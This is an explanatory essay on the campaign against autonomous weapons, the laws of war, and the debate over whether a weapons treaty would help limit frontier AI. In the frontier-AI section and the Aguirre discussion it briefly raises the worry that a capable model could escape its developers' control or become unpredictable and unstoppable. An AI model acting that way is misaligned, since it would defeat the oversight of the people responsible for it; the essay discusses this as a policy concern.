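# The autonomous weapons campaign and the pursuit of limits on frontier AI

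## What are autonomous weapons, humanitarian disarmament and frontier AI limits?

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned since 2013 for an international treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members present this danger of artificial intelligence (AI) as a problem for the laws of war, much as earlier campaigners did with landmines. Other people want governments to limit the most powerful AI models themselves, regardless of how they are used. Some individuals and organisations have worked for both causes, but it is unclear whether the weapons campaign helped the effort to limit AI models, hindered it or had little effect.

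### One strike in three versions

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN diplomats usually call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Selecting a target and applying force are the two critical functions, and a weapon that is autonomous only in other functions does not qualify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes from the definition a drone that merely navigates by itself and a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already picked.

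Suppose an army unit wants to destroy enemy tanks along a wooded road. One option is a remotely piloted drone, which a pilot flies over the road from a cabin far behind the lines. The pilot sees a tank on the screen and fires a missile at it. Nobody is aboard the aircraft, but a person chooses which tank to attack and when.

In the second version, software searches hours of aerial footage and lists a dozen probable tanks, with the most likely first. An officer opens the first entry, looks at the picture and orders artillery to fire. The software is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides whether to strike.

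In the third version, the officer launches a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches a stored description, then dives at it. The description, called a target profile, might combine a tank's shape, speed and heat signature. The officer chose the type of target, the area and the hour, but does not know which vehicle the munition will hit, exactly where and when it will strike, or whether the object that matched is a tank at all. Only this version involves an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC objects to the user not knowing the specific target.

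The definition doesn't require AI. A landmine meets it in a crude way, because the victim's weight sets off the explosion. Some of the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles also meet it. According to the ICRC, armed forces have used such defensive systems for several years, mostly against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians and with a supervisor who can call off the attack. The ICRC is alarmed by the trend towards attacking more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

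The boundary between the second and third versions can be blurry. An officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets after a glance at each is still formally the one who decides, so the software stays outside the definition. Much of the military AI in the news is near this boundary. Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, mentions reports that the United States used AI to identify targets in the Middle East, and adds that this does not rule out human control.

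States took years to settle on a definition of their own. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed it among the main points of disagreement in the UN expert group on the subject. In September 2026, the group adopted a working characterization based on capability. In a machine-generated UN transcript of the group's last day, the chair explains that the designers' purpose and the system's primary function are irrelevant, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". He also distinguishes a particular enemy formation that soldiers have identified themselves from a category such as "tanks", within which the system selects its own targets. A weapon that is given a category of target still fits the characterization, so the munition over the wooded road is an autonomous weapon even though a human chose the profile.

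### The laws of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and which weapons they may use. It binds all parties equally, whoever started the war. Three of its rules come up often in the debate about autonomous weapons.

Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the military ones. It also protects soldiers who are out of the fight. A rifleman who is firing is a lawful target but becomes protected once he lies wounded, although a heat sensor may register much the same shape. Objects can also change status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A munition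 launched while the bus is carrying troops might strike after it has returned to civilian use. The ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status doesn't change.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A sniper on the roof of a building where forty families live is a lawful target, but destroying the building to kill him would almost certainly be unlawful. This rule is a problem for autonomous weapons because its application depends on the target's surroundings. An attacker who may destroy a tank in an empty field may have to spare an identical tank beside a crowded clinic, and a target profile that describes only the tank does not distinguish between the two cases.

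The rule against unnecessary suffering protects soldiers from weapons that inflict injuries beyond what their military purpose can justify. States agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness on this ground, before armies had brought them into regular use. It is the hardest of the three rules to use against autonomous weapons as such, since a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a sensor fired it.

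How much these rules already forbid is disputed. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a human switches the weapon on, because that is the last point at which anyone can make a legal judgement. On this view, the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make while it is active, which is feasible only if it operates in a small area, for a short time and against a narrow range of targets. The ICRC considers weapons that incorporate machine learning (software that derives its behaviour from data) unlawful from the start if the user cannot understand, predict or explain the results, and it compares using them to firing blind. It still wants a new treaty because it expects practice to weaken the existing rules if there are no written limits.

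Russia takes the opposite view. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate accepted that IHL applies in full but saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from fighting.

The campaign's standard is meaningful human control, which means a person must understand what the weapon will do and where, judge whether force is justified there, and be able to stop it. Under a demanding version in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, human decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control at the moment of use, and armed forces may have to run their systems at human speed. Negotiators have tried to turn the idea into rules for how weapons are designed and used. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025),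 a December draft from the expert group, would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They would also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters.

Almost everyone at the talks could accept some wording about control, but they meant different things by it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it did not read the agreed text as requiring constant direct control or setting any standard beyond existing law. Russia would let each state decide what form control should take. On those readings, the officer who set an area and an hour for the loitering munition may well have exercised enough control, though on the campaign's reading the officer probably did not.

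### Humanitarian disarmament and the CCW

Humanitarian disarmament means campaigning to ban or restrict a weapon because of the harm it does to people. The nuclear treaties of the Cold War were instead based on the balance of forces between two rivals. Humanitarian campaigners document the harm, often with survivors, supply diplomats with expertise and draft language, embarrass governments that hold out, and assemble a group of willing states to lead. They also count on stigma, because if enough countries renounce a weapon, some that never signed the treaty may stop using it too.

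The campaign against landmines was the model for humanitarian disarmament. In the mid-1990s, governments meeting in Geneva could agree only on restrictions, which treated "smart" and "dumb" mines differently. A coalition of dissatisfied states and non-governmental organisations then negotiated outside the Geneva talks and in 1997 concluded a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright. Campaigners against cluster munitions later used the same approach.

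States have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that both coalitions left. The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its substance is in attached protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so "any single country can thwart an agreement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). When the parties met in November 2026 to decide whether to open treaty negotiations, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and it was removed, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

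Deciding by consensus keeps the major military powers in the CCW negotiations, and any rule they accept there binds the armies most likely to field the weapons. Campaigners who leave the CCW can write a stronger treaty, but they risk writing it without the countries that matter most. Russia, China and the United States, for example, never joined the landmine ban.

### Frontier AI and two kinds of limit

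General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task and that people can adapt to civilian or military use. The same model may draft a contract, write software and summarise intelligence reports. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. People who want to limit frontier AI are concerned about more than one application. They worry, for instance, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape its developers' control, even if it was never sold for military use.

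Frontier AI and autonomous weapons overlap less than readers might assume from the shared term "AI". The recognition software in a loitering munition can be a simple program that only matches vehicle shapes, and a landmine has no software. A frontier model may never be used in a weapon. When an army uses one to read reports or rank targets for an officer, the model is a decision-support system, which the definition of autonomous weapons excludes.

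A development limit is a rule on whether or how a developer may train or build a model, and it applies before anyone uses the model. One example is a training pause, under which companies would stop training models above a stated size for a fixed period. Another is a capability threshold. If tests showed that a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, for example, its developer would have to halt work or add safeguards before continuing. A government could also require a licence to begin a very large training run.

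A use limit is a rule on what people may do with a finished model or weapon. For example, a government might let phone makers use a face-recognition model to unlock a handset but forbid the police to run it on street cameras. Use limits are comparatively easy to defend because supporters can point to a particular act and the people it hurts. But they depend on users obeying, and they don't cover uses that lawmakers failed to foresee. Development limits reach further, but they hold back harmless applications along with dangerous ones, and someone has to check what laboratories are doing.

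A treaty on autonomous weapons would mainly limit the use of one class of products, though negotiators have fought over how far it should also cover their development. The central prohibitions in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 concerned the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Under the draft, states would also refrain from manufacturing such weapons and take the rules into account in design and development. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation that belongs to the campaign, reports that the final version of September 2026 "removes references to design and development", and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Türkiye went further. The United Nations transcript records its understanding that nothing in the report affects legitimate research and development or obliges anyone to share source code or training data.

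The ICRC, by contrast, had proposed a ban on both developing and using autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person. This would be a strict limit on development, but only for a category of weapon. A company could still train a general-purpose model that recognises people in photographs, and make it as capable as it liked. The ban would apply once somebody set out to build such a weapon around the model.

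Campaigners have worked for more than a decade on a rule of this kind, which would govern what armies may do with certain weapons. Did their work help bring about limits on how companies build the most capable AI models, or would people have come to demand those limits without it?

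## How did a danger from AI come to be campaigned against under the laws of war?

The first people to organise against autonomous weapons were academics. A few had published warnings as early as 2004, and in 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began urging governments to agree on a code of conduct. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Sharkey had no experience of advocacy, so the group sought help from organisations that had it. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) reports that Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both turned the group down, dismissing the subject as "too science-fiction", although Human Rights Watch was coordinating a worldwide campaign against autonomous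 weapons four years later.

### From robotics to humanitarian disarmament

Interest grew first among veterans of the campaign against cluster munitions. Two of them, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, had set up a small British non-governmental organisation (NGO), Article 36, to work on whatever weapons they thought needed attention. In March 2012, Article 36 became the first NGO to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*. Seven organisations met in New York that October and agreed to form a coalition. In November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch (2013) described as a 50-page outline of their legal, ethical and policy concerns.

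The coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in London on 23 April 2013. In *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, Conor Fortune described a life-size talking robot outside Parliament and wrote that the organisers hoped to build on the strategies of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. The coalition's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of these weapons before any army had them.

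The campaigners gave several reasons. Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". The first of the campaign's detailed concerns was that a robot would lack the judgement to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality in the laws of war. Nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer would answer for an unlawful killing. Countries might race to build the weapons, and leaders might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. Sharkey added that an enemy could hack, jam or fool the machines. None of these reasons concerned what AI might do outside war.

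Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, has studied why advocacy networks take up some issues and ignore others. In her account, a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. They have staff, money, credibility and access to diplomats, and smaller organisations look to them to see whether an issue is worth the effort. In humanitarian disarmament, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Carpenter's evidence is mostly about timing. She recalls in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that other advocates had virtually ignored the academics for eight years, yet nine established organisations joined the steering committee within a month of the Human Rights Watch report.

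Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that Human Rights Watch led the way. They studied six disarmament campaigns using links between organisations' websites, interviews with campaigners and staff careers. Mostly the same people ran one campaign after another, moving between employers. Inside Human Rights Watch, a memo on autonomous weapons had circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency", and work picked up only after Article 36 called for a ban. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen infer that Human Rights Watch acted when it did because it feared losing control of how the issue was defined. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that Article 36 persuaded its old allies the danger was serious.

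Either way, the people who took over the issue applied the method they had long practised. Regulating degrees of autonomy in detail would have required ICRAC's technical knowledge, while a ban on humanitarian grounds suited the veterans of the landmine campaign. "We don't do arms control," Mary Wareham, the campaign's first coordinator, told the two researchers. She described Human Rights Watch's work as humanitarian disarmament. By the time of the launch, ICRAC also supported a ban on armed robots that choose their own targets, so its academics were not simply overruled.

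### How campaigners made landmines unacceptable

The landmine veterans' method relies on grafting, which means tying a proposed norm to an accepted one so that it gains authority from the older one. The political scientist Richard Price used the idea in 1998 to explain how governments changed their minds about anti-personnel mines. For most of the twentieth century, armies had regarded mines as ordinary, lawful weapons for protecting borders and positions.

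Campaigners against mines started from a rule that governments already accepted, the rule of distinction, and had to show that mines broke it. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, including a farmer who goes back to his field years after the war, and campaigners put such victims at the centre of their case. Individual stories could not show how common the injuries were, so the ICRC and human rights groups gathered data from field hospitals. The data showed for the first time how many people mines were injuring, and in how many countries. The campaign also used photographs of amputees to show who the victims were.

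Once they had documented the victims, campaigners could call the mine itself indiscriminate and compare it with weapons that governments already considered unacceptable. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) summarises Price's examples of the older norms, which were the taboo on chemical weapons and the laws of war. The comparison stigmatised mines, so any government that kept them had to explain why, and it no longer mattered much whether its army laid them carefully. Campaigners also published lists of helpful and obstructive states and cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

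States signed the ban on landmines 14 months after Canada opened talks. The stigma against mines was soon strong enough to support a second ban. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, describe how campaigners used it to win a ban on cluster munitions, because unexploded bomblets, like mines, kill civilians long after the fighting ends.

### Why the graft fits autonomous weapons badly

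In 2020 the same two scholars examined how well this method suited autonomous weapons by comparing the campaign with two that had succeeded, against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Diplomats often cite both as precedents, the laser ban from inside the CCW and the mine ban from outside it. For each weapon, the scholars looked at how campaigners presented the problem and tied it to existing norms, whom they mobilised and lobbied, and which forum they used.

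They found little wrong with the new campaign's lobbying and coalition-building, which resembled what had worked before. But the method was poorly suited to the weapon, and the campaign lacked the support needed to move the talks out of the CCW. The table gives the main differences as of 2020.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the ban covers** | Lasers designed to blind permanently | A recognisable device | A function that many weapons can have |
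| **Typical injury** | Blindness | Loss of a limb | None of its own |
| **Evidence** | Medical knowledge of a familiar disability | Hospital data, photographs, survivors | No casualty data or images |
| **Accepted rule** | No unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Distinction, though some uses may comply |
| **Message** | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Stop killer robots |
| **Leading states** | Sweden and France | Canada | None |

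Engineers can add autonomy to a drone, a gun turret or a submarine, and an operator may switch it on for one task and off for the next. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and it is hard to attach a stigma to a weapon that people cannot recognise.

Surgeons in a field hospital could count mine injuries, but they could not tell from a shrapnel wound whether a person or an autonomous weapon had picked the target. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen in a 2017 interview that earlier campaigns had relied on the victims' perspective, and that this one could not because nobody had used the weapons. Reports of battlefield use came later.

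The legal argument against autonomous weapons is weaker than the one against mines, which cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. An autonomous weapon that attacks only warships on the open sea might never endanger a civilian, and even some opponents accept that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully in narrow circumstances. Autonomous weapons do clearly violate the standard of meaningful human control, but that standard was not yet law, so it gave the campaign little authority.

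Williams's name for the weapons, "killer robots", is memorable and attracts the press, but it also makes them sound imaginary. Human Rights Watch had once rejected the subject for that reason, but after the launch it used the association with science fiction. In October 2013 its arms director, Steve Goose, warned that killer robots might go from "a science fiction nightmare to a deadly reality" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Governments that opposed a treaty found this association useful. Russia told the CCW in 2017 that the main problem with the discussion was the lack of working examples of such weapons.

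Because both earlier campaigns succeeded, the comparison can show what autonomous weapons lack but not which missing element matters most, as the two scholars acknowledge. Military value is a strong candidate. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, consider it potentially the most important difference from landmines. By the 1990s, the major armies had better ways to slow an enemy down, so they lost little by giving up mines. Autonomous weapons might stop a swarm of missiles, react faster than any human crew and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Governments that expect those advantages might have refused a ban no matter how well campaigners argued for it.

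### Indiscriminate harm or human dignity?

Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to change their main argument, because the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate depends on how well the weapons work. If a munition mistakes civilian lorries for military ones 10% of the time, and human pilots do so 2% of the time, that is a good reason to keep the munition away from roads. But if engineers cut its error rate to 0.5%, the same reasoning favours the munition over the pilot, and a campaign that has talked mostly about mistakes loses its main objection.

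Under this argument, even an inaccurate weapon might be acceptable if an army used it only where there were no civilians. The argument would therefore probably lead to restrictions on use rather than the ban the campaign wanted. Rosert and Sauer also dislike its implication that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as no civilian is harmed.

The argument from dignity is that a machine has no conception of what it means to take a life, so when it selects and kills a person, it treats that person as a data point. On this view, the wrong is the same whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian, and whether or not the machine identified the victim correctly, so better sensors would not remove the objection.

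Critics object that dignity is a vague idea. Rosert and Sauer reply that the laws of war rely on proportionality and unnecessary suffering, which are vague too. Some critics say it makes no difference to the dead who or what killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society whose soldiers no longer carry the burden of killing may lose its restraint. They concede that dignity carries less weight in the CCW, a forum about IHL, but thought the talks might well move to another forum. They also cite polls in which 55% of Americans and 71% of Germans opposed autonomous weapons, and suspect that most people react instinctively rather than from a view of the law.

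Supporters of the dignity argument must explain why selection by a sensor is worse than artillery fire, since artillery crews also kill people they have never seen or individually chosen. Their position becomes even harder to defend if autonomous weapons turn out to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, which some roboticists think possible. Anyone who still wanted a ban for the sake of dignity would then have to accept the extra deaths. Campaigners who rely on preventing civilian harm would no longer have a reason to want the ban.

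In their 2020 comparison, the two scholars also advised campaigners to seek a duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a class of weapons. If lawmakers required human control over every use of force, they would not have to decide which machines count as killer robots. Campaigners already had the idea, as Article 36 had called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" before the London launch.

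Together, the arguments from dignity and human control make a more durable case against autonomous weapons than the argument from indiscriminate harm, because progress in AI does not weaken them. But they also tie the case more closely to killing. An objection to machines choosing human targets is not, by itself, a reason to limit a general-purpose model that does not select targets.

### Too much stigma?

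Solovyeva and Hynek question whether campaigners should try to stigmatise such a complicated weapon. They argue that raising too much alarm, through too many different voices, can make a ban less likely. As scientists, companies, officials and journalists took up the cause, they described the weapon in incompatible ways. They disagreed about whether killer robots already existed, and whether the term meant any weapon that selects its own targets or only weapons that kill people.

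Supporters also linked the issue to other fears, including weapons of mass destruction and AI that turns on its makers, while the press illustrated it with the Terminator films. This let opponents dismiss the exaggeration without answering the argument. In 2020 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, asked who would not oppose killer robots like those in the films, and added that the world was hardly heading towards them. Solovyeva and Hynek would prefer a narrower debate among experts, aimed at the minimum that all states could accept.

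Solovyeva and Hynek's examples show that supporters contradicted one another and that unfriendly governments took advantage. But those governments might still have rejected limits if everyone had spoken precisely. The CCW's expert group has discussed definitions since 2017 in much the way they recommend, and its work has not led to a treaty either.

The campaign rejected comparisons with the Terminator from its first day, when Sharkey told the press that killer robots were computer-directed weapons with no will of their own. The campaign used a talking robot to make this point, which was an odd choice. It also maintained that stigma was working, and in 2019 it reported that a stigma was already forming around weapons without meaningful human control. That is hard to verify while there is no treaty for states to obey or break.

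Campaigners did change how they described the weapon. In 2013 they opposed "fully autonomous" weapons that operate without human supervision, and governments could reply that nobody had any. By 2021 they were increasingly leaving out "fully", and they defined the weapon as one whose user does not decide the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. Even a simple loitering munition can meet that definition. The campaign's 2019 treaty proposals included a duty to maintain human control, and its later talk of "digital dehumanisation" is close to the argument from dignity.

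The campaign has kept the humanitarian approach. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners, all of whom still valued the approach. The clinic helped to write *Losing Humanity*, so this defence comes from inside the movement. The paper recommends adding appeals to national security, such as the argument that a ban also keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. It blames the lack of progress in the CCW on Russia's use of the consensus rule.

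Yet the landmine ban has lost support. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the treaty on grounds of national security, and Ukraine suspended it. Campaigners who model a new ban on the treaty can rely only on the authority it still has, and several European governments have decided that their security comes before it when they feel threatened.

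## Why did some expect an autonomous weapons treaty to lead to limits on advanced AI?

The veterans of the landmine campaign wanted a treaty because of what autonomous weapons would do to people in war. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, was also worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at nearly any intellectual task. It thought a weapons treaty would be good practice for controlling AGI.

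*FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) called the weapons an early test of whether countries could cooperate on AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, made the fullest case for this view that November in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020). He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and he had the impression that many of them thought autonomous weapons were a problem for others to work on.

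### A trial run for AGI

Aguirre starts from the similarities between autonomous weapons and AGI. Countries may race to build either one because each fears that a rival will build it first, and people in a race tend to neglect safety. Both technologies are dangerous at first because they are unreliable, and later because they are capable. Armies and governments are certain to be involved in autonomous weapons and may well be involved in AGI. Developers of both are likely to work in secret, and it is unclear who would be responsible for harm done by either kind of system.

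Loss of control is the parallel he develops furthest. A commander needs to know what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict a weapon can also defeat it, so designers have a reason to make it hard to predict. When two such weapons meet, they may react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. People who worry about AGI similarly fear a capable system that its makers can neither predict nor stop.

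Aguirre thought a treaty would give rival governments experience in limiting AI together, and methods and institutions they could use again. It would also distinguish decisions that people may hand over to machines from those they may not. Jones emphasized this distinction. She argued that if governments accept that an algorithm may decide to kill someone, it is hard to see how they could insist on human responsibility for an algorithm's decisions in courts or hospitals.

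Aguirre thought existing AI bodies could not provide this experience. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that has issued principles on AI, tends to deliberately leave out military questions because agreement is easier without them. He thought the same was true of standards bodies and the regulations then taking shape in the European Union. None would provide practice in handling disputes over military power, which he expected to dominate the worst kind of race to AGI.

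He also thought autonomous weapons were the easiest subject for military powers to agree on. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race, few companies yet made money from the weapons, and a survey commissioned by Stop Killer Robots had found that 61% of respondents opposed their use and 22% supported it. He wanted only some of these weapons banned, and thought governments could start by banning cheap drones that hunt people, leave missile defences alone and negotiate over everything in between.

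### Landmines or biological weapons?

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued against the campaign on an effective altruism forum in 2017. He wrote that AGI would have so many uses that restricting one or two would hardly affect its development. He also thought arms control worked only for weapons that were not vital to national security. He expected armies to demand more safety and reliability from a machine built to kill than anyone would demand from AI in other uses. He therefore wanted safety researchers to work with armies and apply the lessons to other AI.

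Bogosian replied at length to Aguirre's essay on the same forum. He doubted that people had learned much about coordinating on AGI from the landmine treaty, which technically bans a simple kind of autonomous weapon, but he allowed that they might have. Aguirre rejected the landmine comparison in favor of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, from which he thought governments had learned something about managing a dangerous technology together.

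The Biological Weapons Convention is the better fit in some respects. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it, whereas the major military powers stayed out of the landmine ban, and it forbids developing the weapons as well as using them. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of it. It also does not restrict civilian biology, so a treaty modelled on it would set a precedent for cooperation among rivals but not for limits on the underlying technology.

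Bogosian also thought weapons were a hard place to start. Arms manufacturers could lobby for them, governments would cite national security, and any reluctance to build them would fade as they proved useful in battle. He expected agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing to come more easily. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cared enough about those subjects to negotiate a treaty on them, and that the point was to show that rivals could agree on something that mattered to their armies.

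This reply is in tension with his claim that weapons are an easy case. If armies would lose little by giving up autonomous weapons, a treaty is weak evidence that they would give up AGI, which they might want far more. A treaty would be an impressive precedent if armies badly wanted the weapons, but then it would be very hard to get. The argument is strongest for weapons that armies value but could do without.

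The two men also had different aims for AGI. Bogosian wanted to prepare for its safe development rather than for a ban on it, so he thought a weapons ban would give governments the wrong kind of practice. Aguirre replied that governments could still practise on non-lethal systems and on defences. Bogosian's objection is weaker for anyone who wants to ban AGI altogether, as Aguirre later proposed.

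On LessWrong, where Aguirre also posted the essay, a reader complained that FLI assumed a good law on autonomous weapons was available. The reader argued that laws have to be simple, and that a rule requiring a human in the loop might only produce an officer who presses "confirm" all day. If FLI pushed for a bad law, people would trust it less when it later made proposals about AGI. Aguirre answered that armies will have some policy on these weapons with or without a treaty, so the choice is between policies. He added that the experts FLI had brought together to work out details had come up with plenty of good ideas. Those ideas are a reason to keep drafting, but they don't show that a workable rule exists.

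Aguirre conceded more to a reader who thought that AGI might well come from companies building commercial products. He agreed that, in that case, work on weapons would set less of a precedent and bodies like the OECD would matter more. AGI development has since moved in that direction. Five years later, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wrote that a handful of massive private companies were developing AGI, though he also thought military leaders privately wanted to get it first.

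### Two calculations

Aguirre had a separate reason for concern, which was that autonomous weapons might be catastrophic in themselves. He supported this with two rough calculations.

One is about the small armed drones that FLI had made famous in its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. Aguirre supposed that factories could one day make them for $100 each. If half of them succeeded, each death would take two drones, or $200. He doubled that to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million.

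Aguirre compared this with a nuclear warhead, which he priced at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. He used an estimate that a warhead detonated over San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. At that toll, a $20 million warhead would cost $100 per death and a $200 million one $1,000, so the drones are in the same range. A country using drones would also avoid the billions it costs to develop a bomb. Aguirre counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if a single person can use it to kill many people without commanding an army, and on these figures the drones qualify.

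The calculation assumes that the last drone finds a victim as easily as the first, which Bogosian doubted. He pointed out that $100 drones had a range of about 100 metres, and that models that could fly a few kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. He added that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and that the rest would run for cover once the explosions began. He also thought no terrorist group could build hundreds of thousands of drones. Aguirre called Bogosian's argument speculative because it assumed that attackers would not improve their weapons and that defenders would protect every target. Aguirre did agree that small states were a greater danger than terrorists.

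Later evidence is mixed. In 2022 Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined whether drone swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. At Aguirre's prices, a million deaths would take two million drones, costing $400 million. The three researchers thought such a catastrophe unlikely in the near term, because production limits and costs meant swarms could not compete with existing weapons of mass destruction.

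Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, was more impressed by the original estimate. In the organization's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), he reported that Ukraine's drones could kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 million. But the figure covers Ukrainian drones in general, which are killing soldiers at the front during a long war, so it supports Aguirre's guess about price more than his picture of a sudden attack on a city.

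His other calculation is a reply to people who favour autonomous weapons because they would spare soldiers. Suppose that *S* soldiers would die in a war fought by humans, that a nuclear war would kill *N* people, and that replacing the soldiers with machines raises the probability of nuclear war from *p* to *q*. Expected deaths are *S* + *pN* with soldiers and *qN* with machines, so they are higher with machines whenever (*q* − *p*)*N* is greater than *S*. If *S* is 50,000 and *N* is one billion, raising the probability of nuclear war by one in 20,000 is enough to cancel the benefit.

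Aguirre assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. He cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one in the next few decades. He supposed that autonomous weapons would raise that chance by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. The added risk would then amount to between 500,000 expected deaths (a tenth of 0.5% of one billion) and about 140 million, which he rounded up to 150 million.

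Bogosian thought the middle of the range was more realistic than either end. With four billion deaths and a 10% chance of war, the expected death toll is 40 million. He compared this with the number of lives that automation might save. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if autonomous weapons cut that by a quarter, they would save around 650,000 people over three decades. That is more than Aguirre's lowest estimate and far less than the middle one.

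Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could cancel out the 650,000 lives that Bogosian estimates autonomous weapons would save. The increase would have to be about 0.2% of the current risk using the middle figures, or 13% using the lowest. So Aguirre is probably right that the weapons would lead to more deaths than they prevent, provided they make nuclear war more likely at all.

Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to lead to escalation because machines might start and widen a fight before anyone could intervene. Bogosian wasn't convinced, arguing that a government can accept compensation for a wrecked machine but not for dead soldiers, so a clash between machines might be easier to settle. Both effects are plausible, and neither man had data on which is larger.

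The precedent argument does not depend on either calculation. Someone who thinks that armed drones will never rival nuclear weapons, and that machines will make war less bloody, could still want a treaty to give governments practice before AGI arrives. People could also want a treaty solely because they accept both calculations, without expecting it to help with AGI.

### The same worry without a treaty

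Christian Ruhl shared Aguirre's concern about autonomous weapons but doubted that a treaty was the best response. His report for Founders Pledge, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022), advised donors who wanted to reduce the danger. Its summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, lists AGI, nuclear war and conflict between great powers among the dangers that military AI could make worse. Armies that compete over AI may cut corners on safety, which could affect how people build much more capable systems later.

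The report judged a legally binding ban "not the most tractable solution" and criticised the largest organisations for concentrating on humanitarian issues. Ruhl recommended starting with the few countries most likely to build the weapons rather than trying to include every country. Donors could fund research and confidence-building measures, modest steps such as sharing information that reduce the risk of a misunderstanding leading to war.

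There is a good argument for this if nuclear escalation is the main danger. Maas and colleagues also thought AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms, and they described six ways it could happen. Some of the AI they described would be used in nuclear command systems but would not itself be a weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

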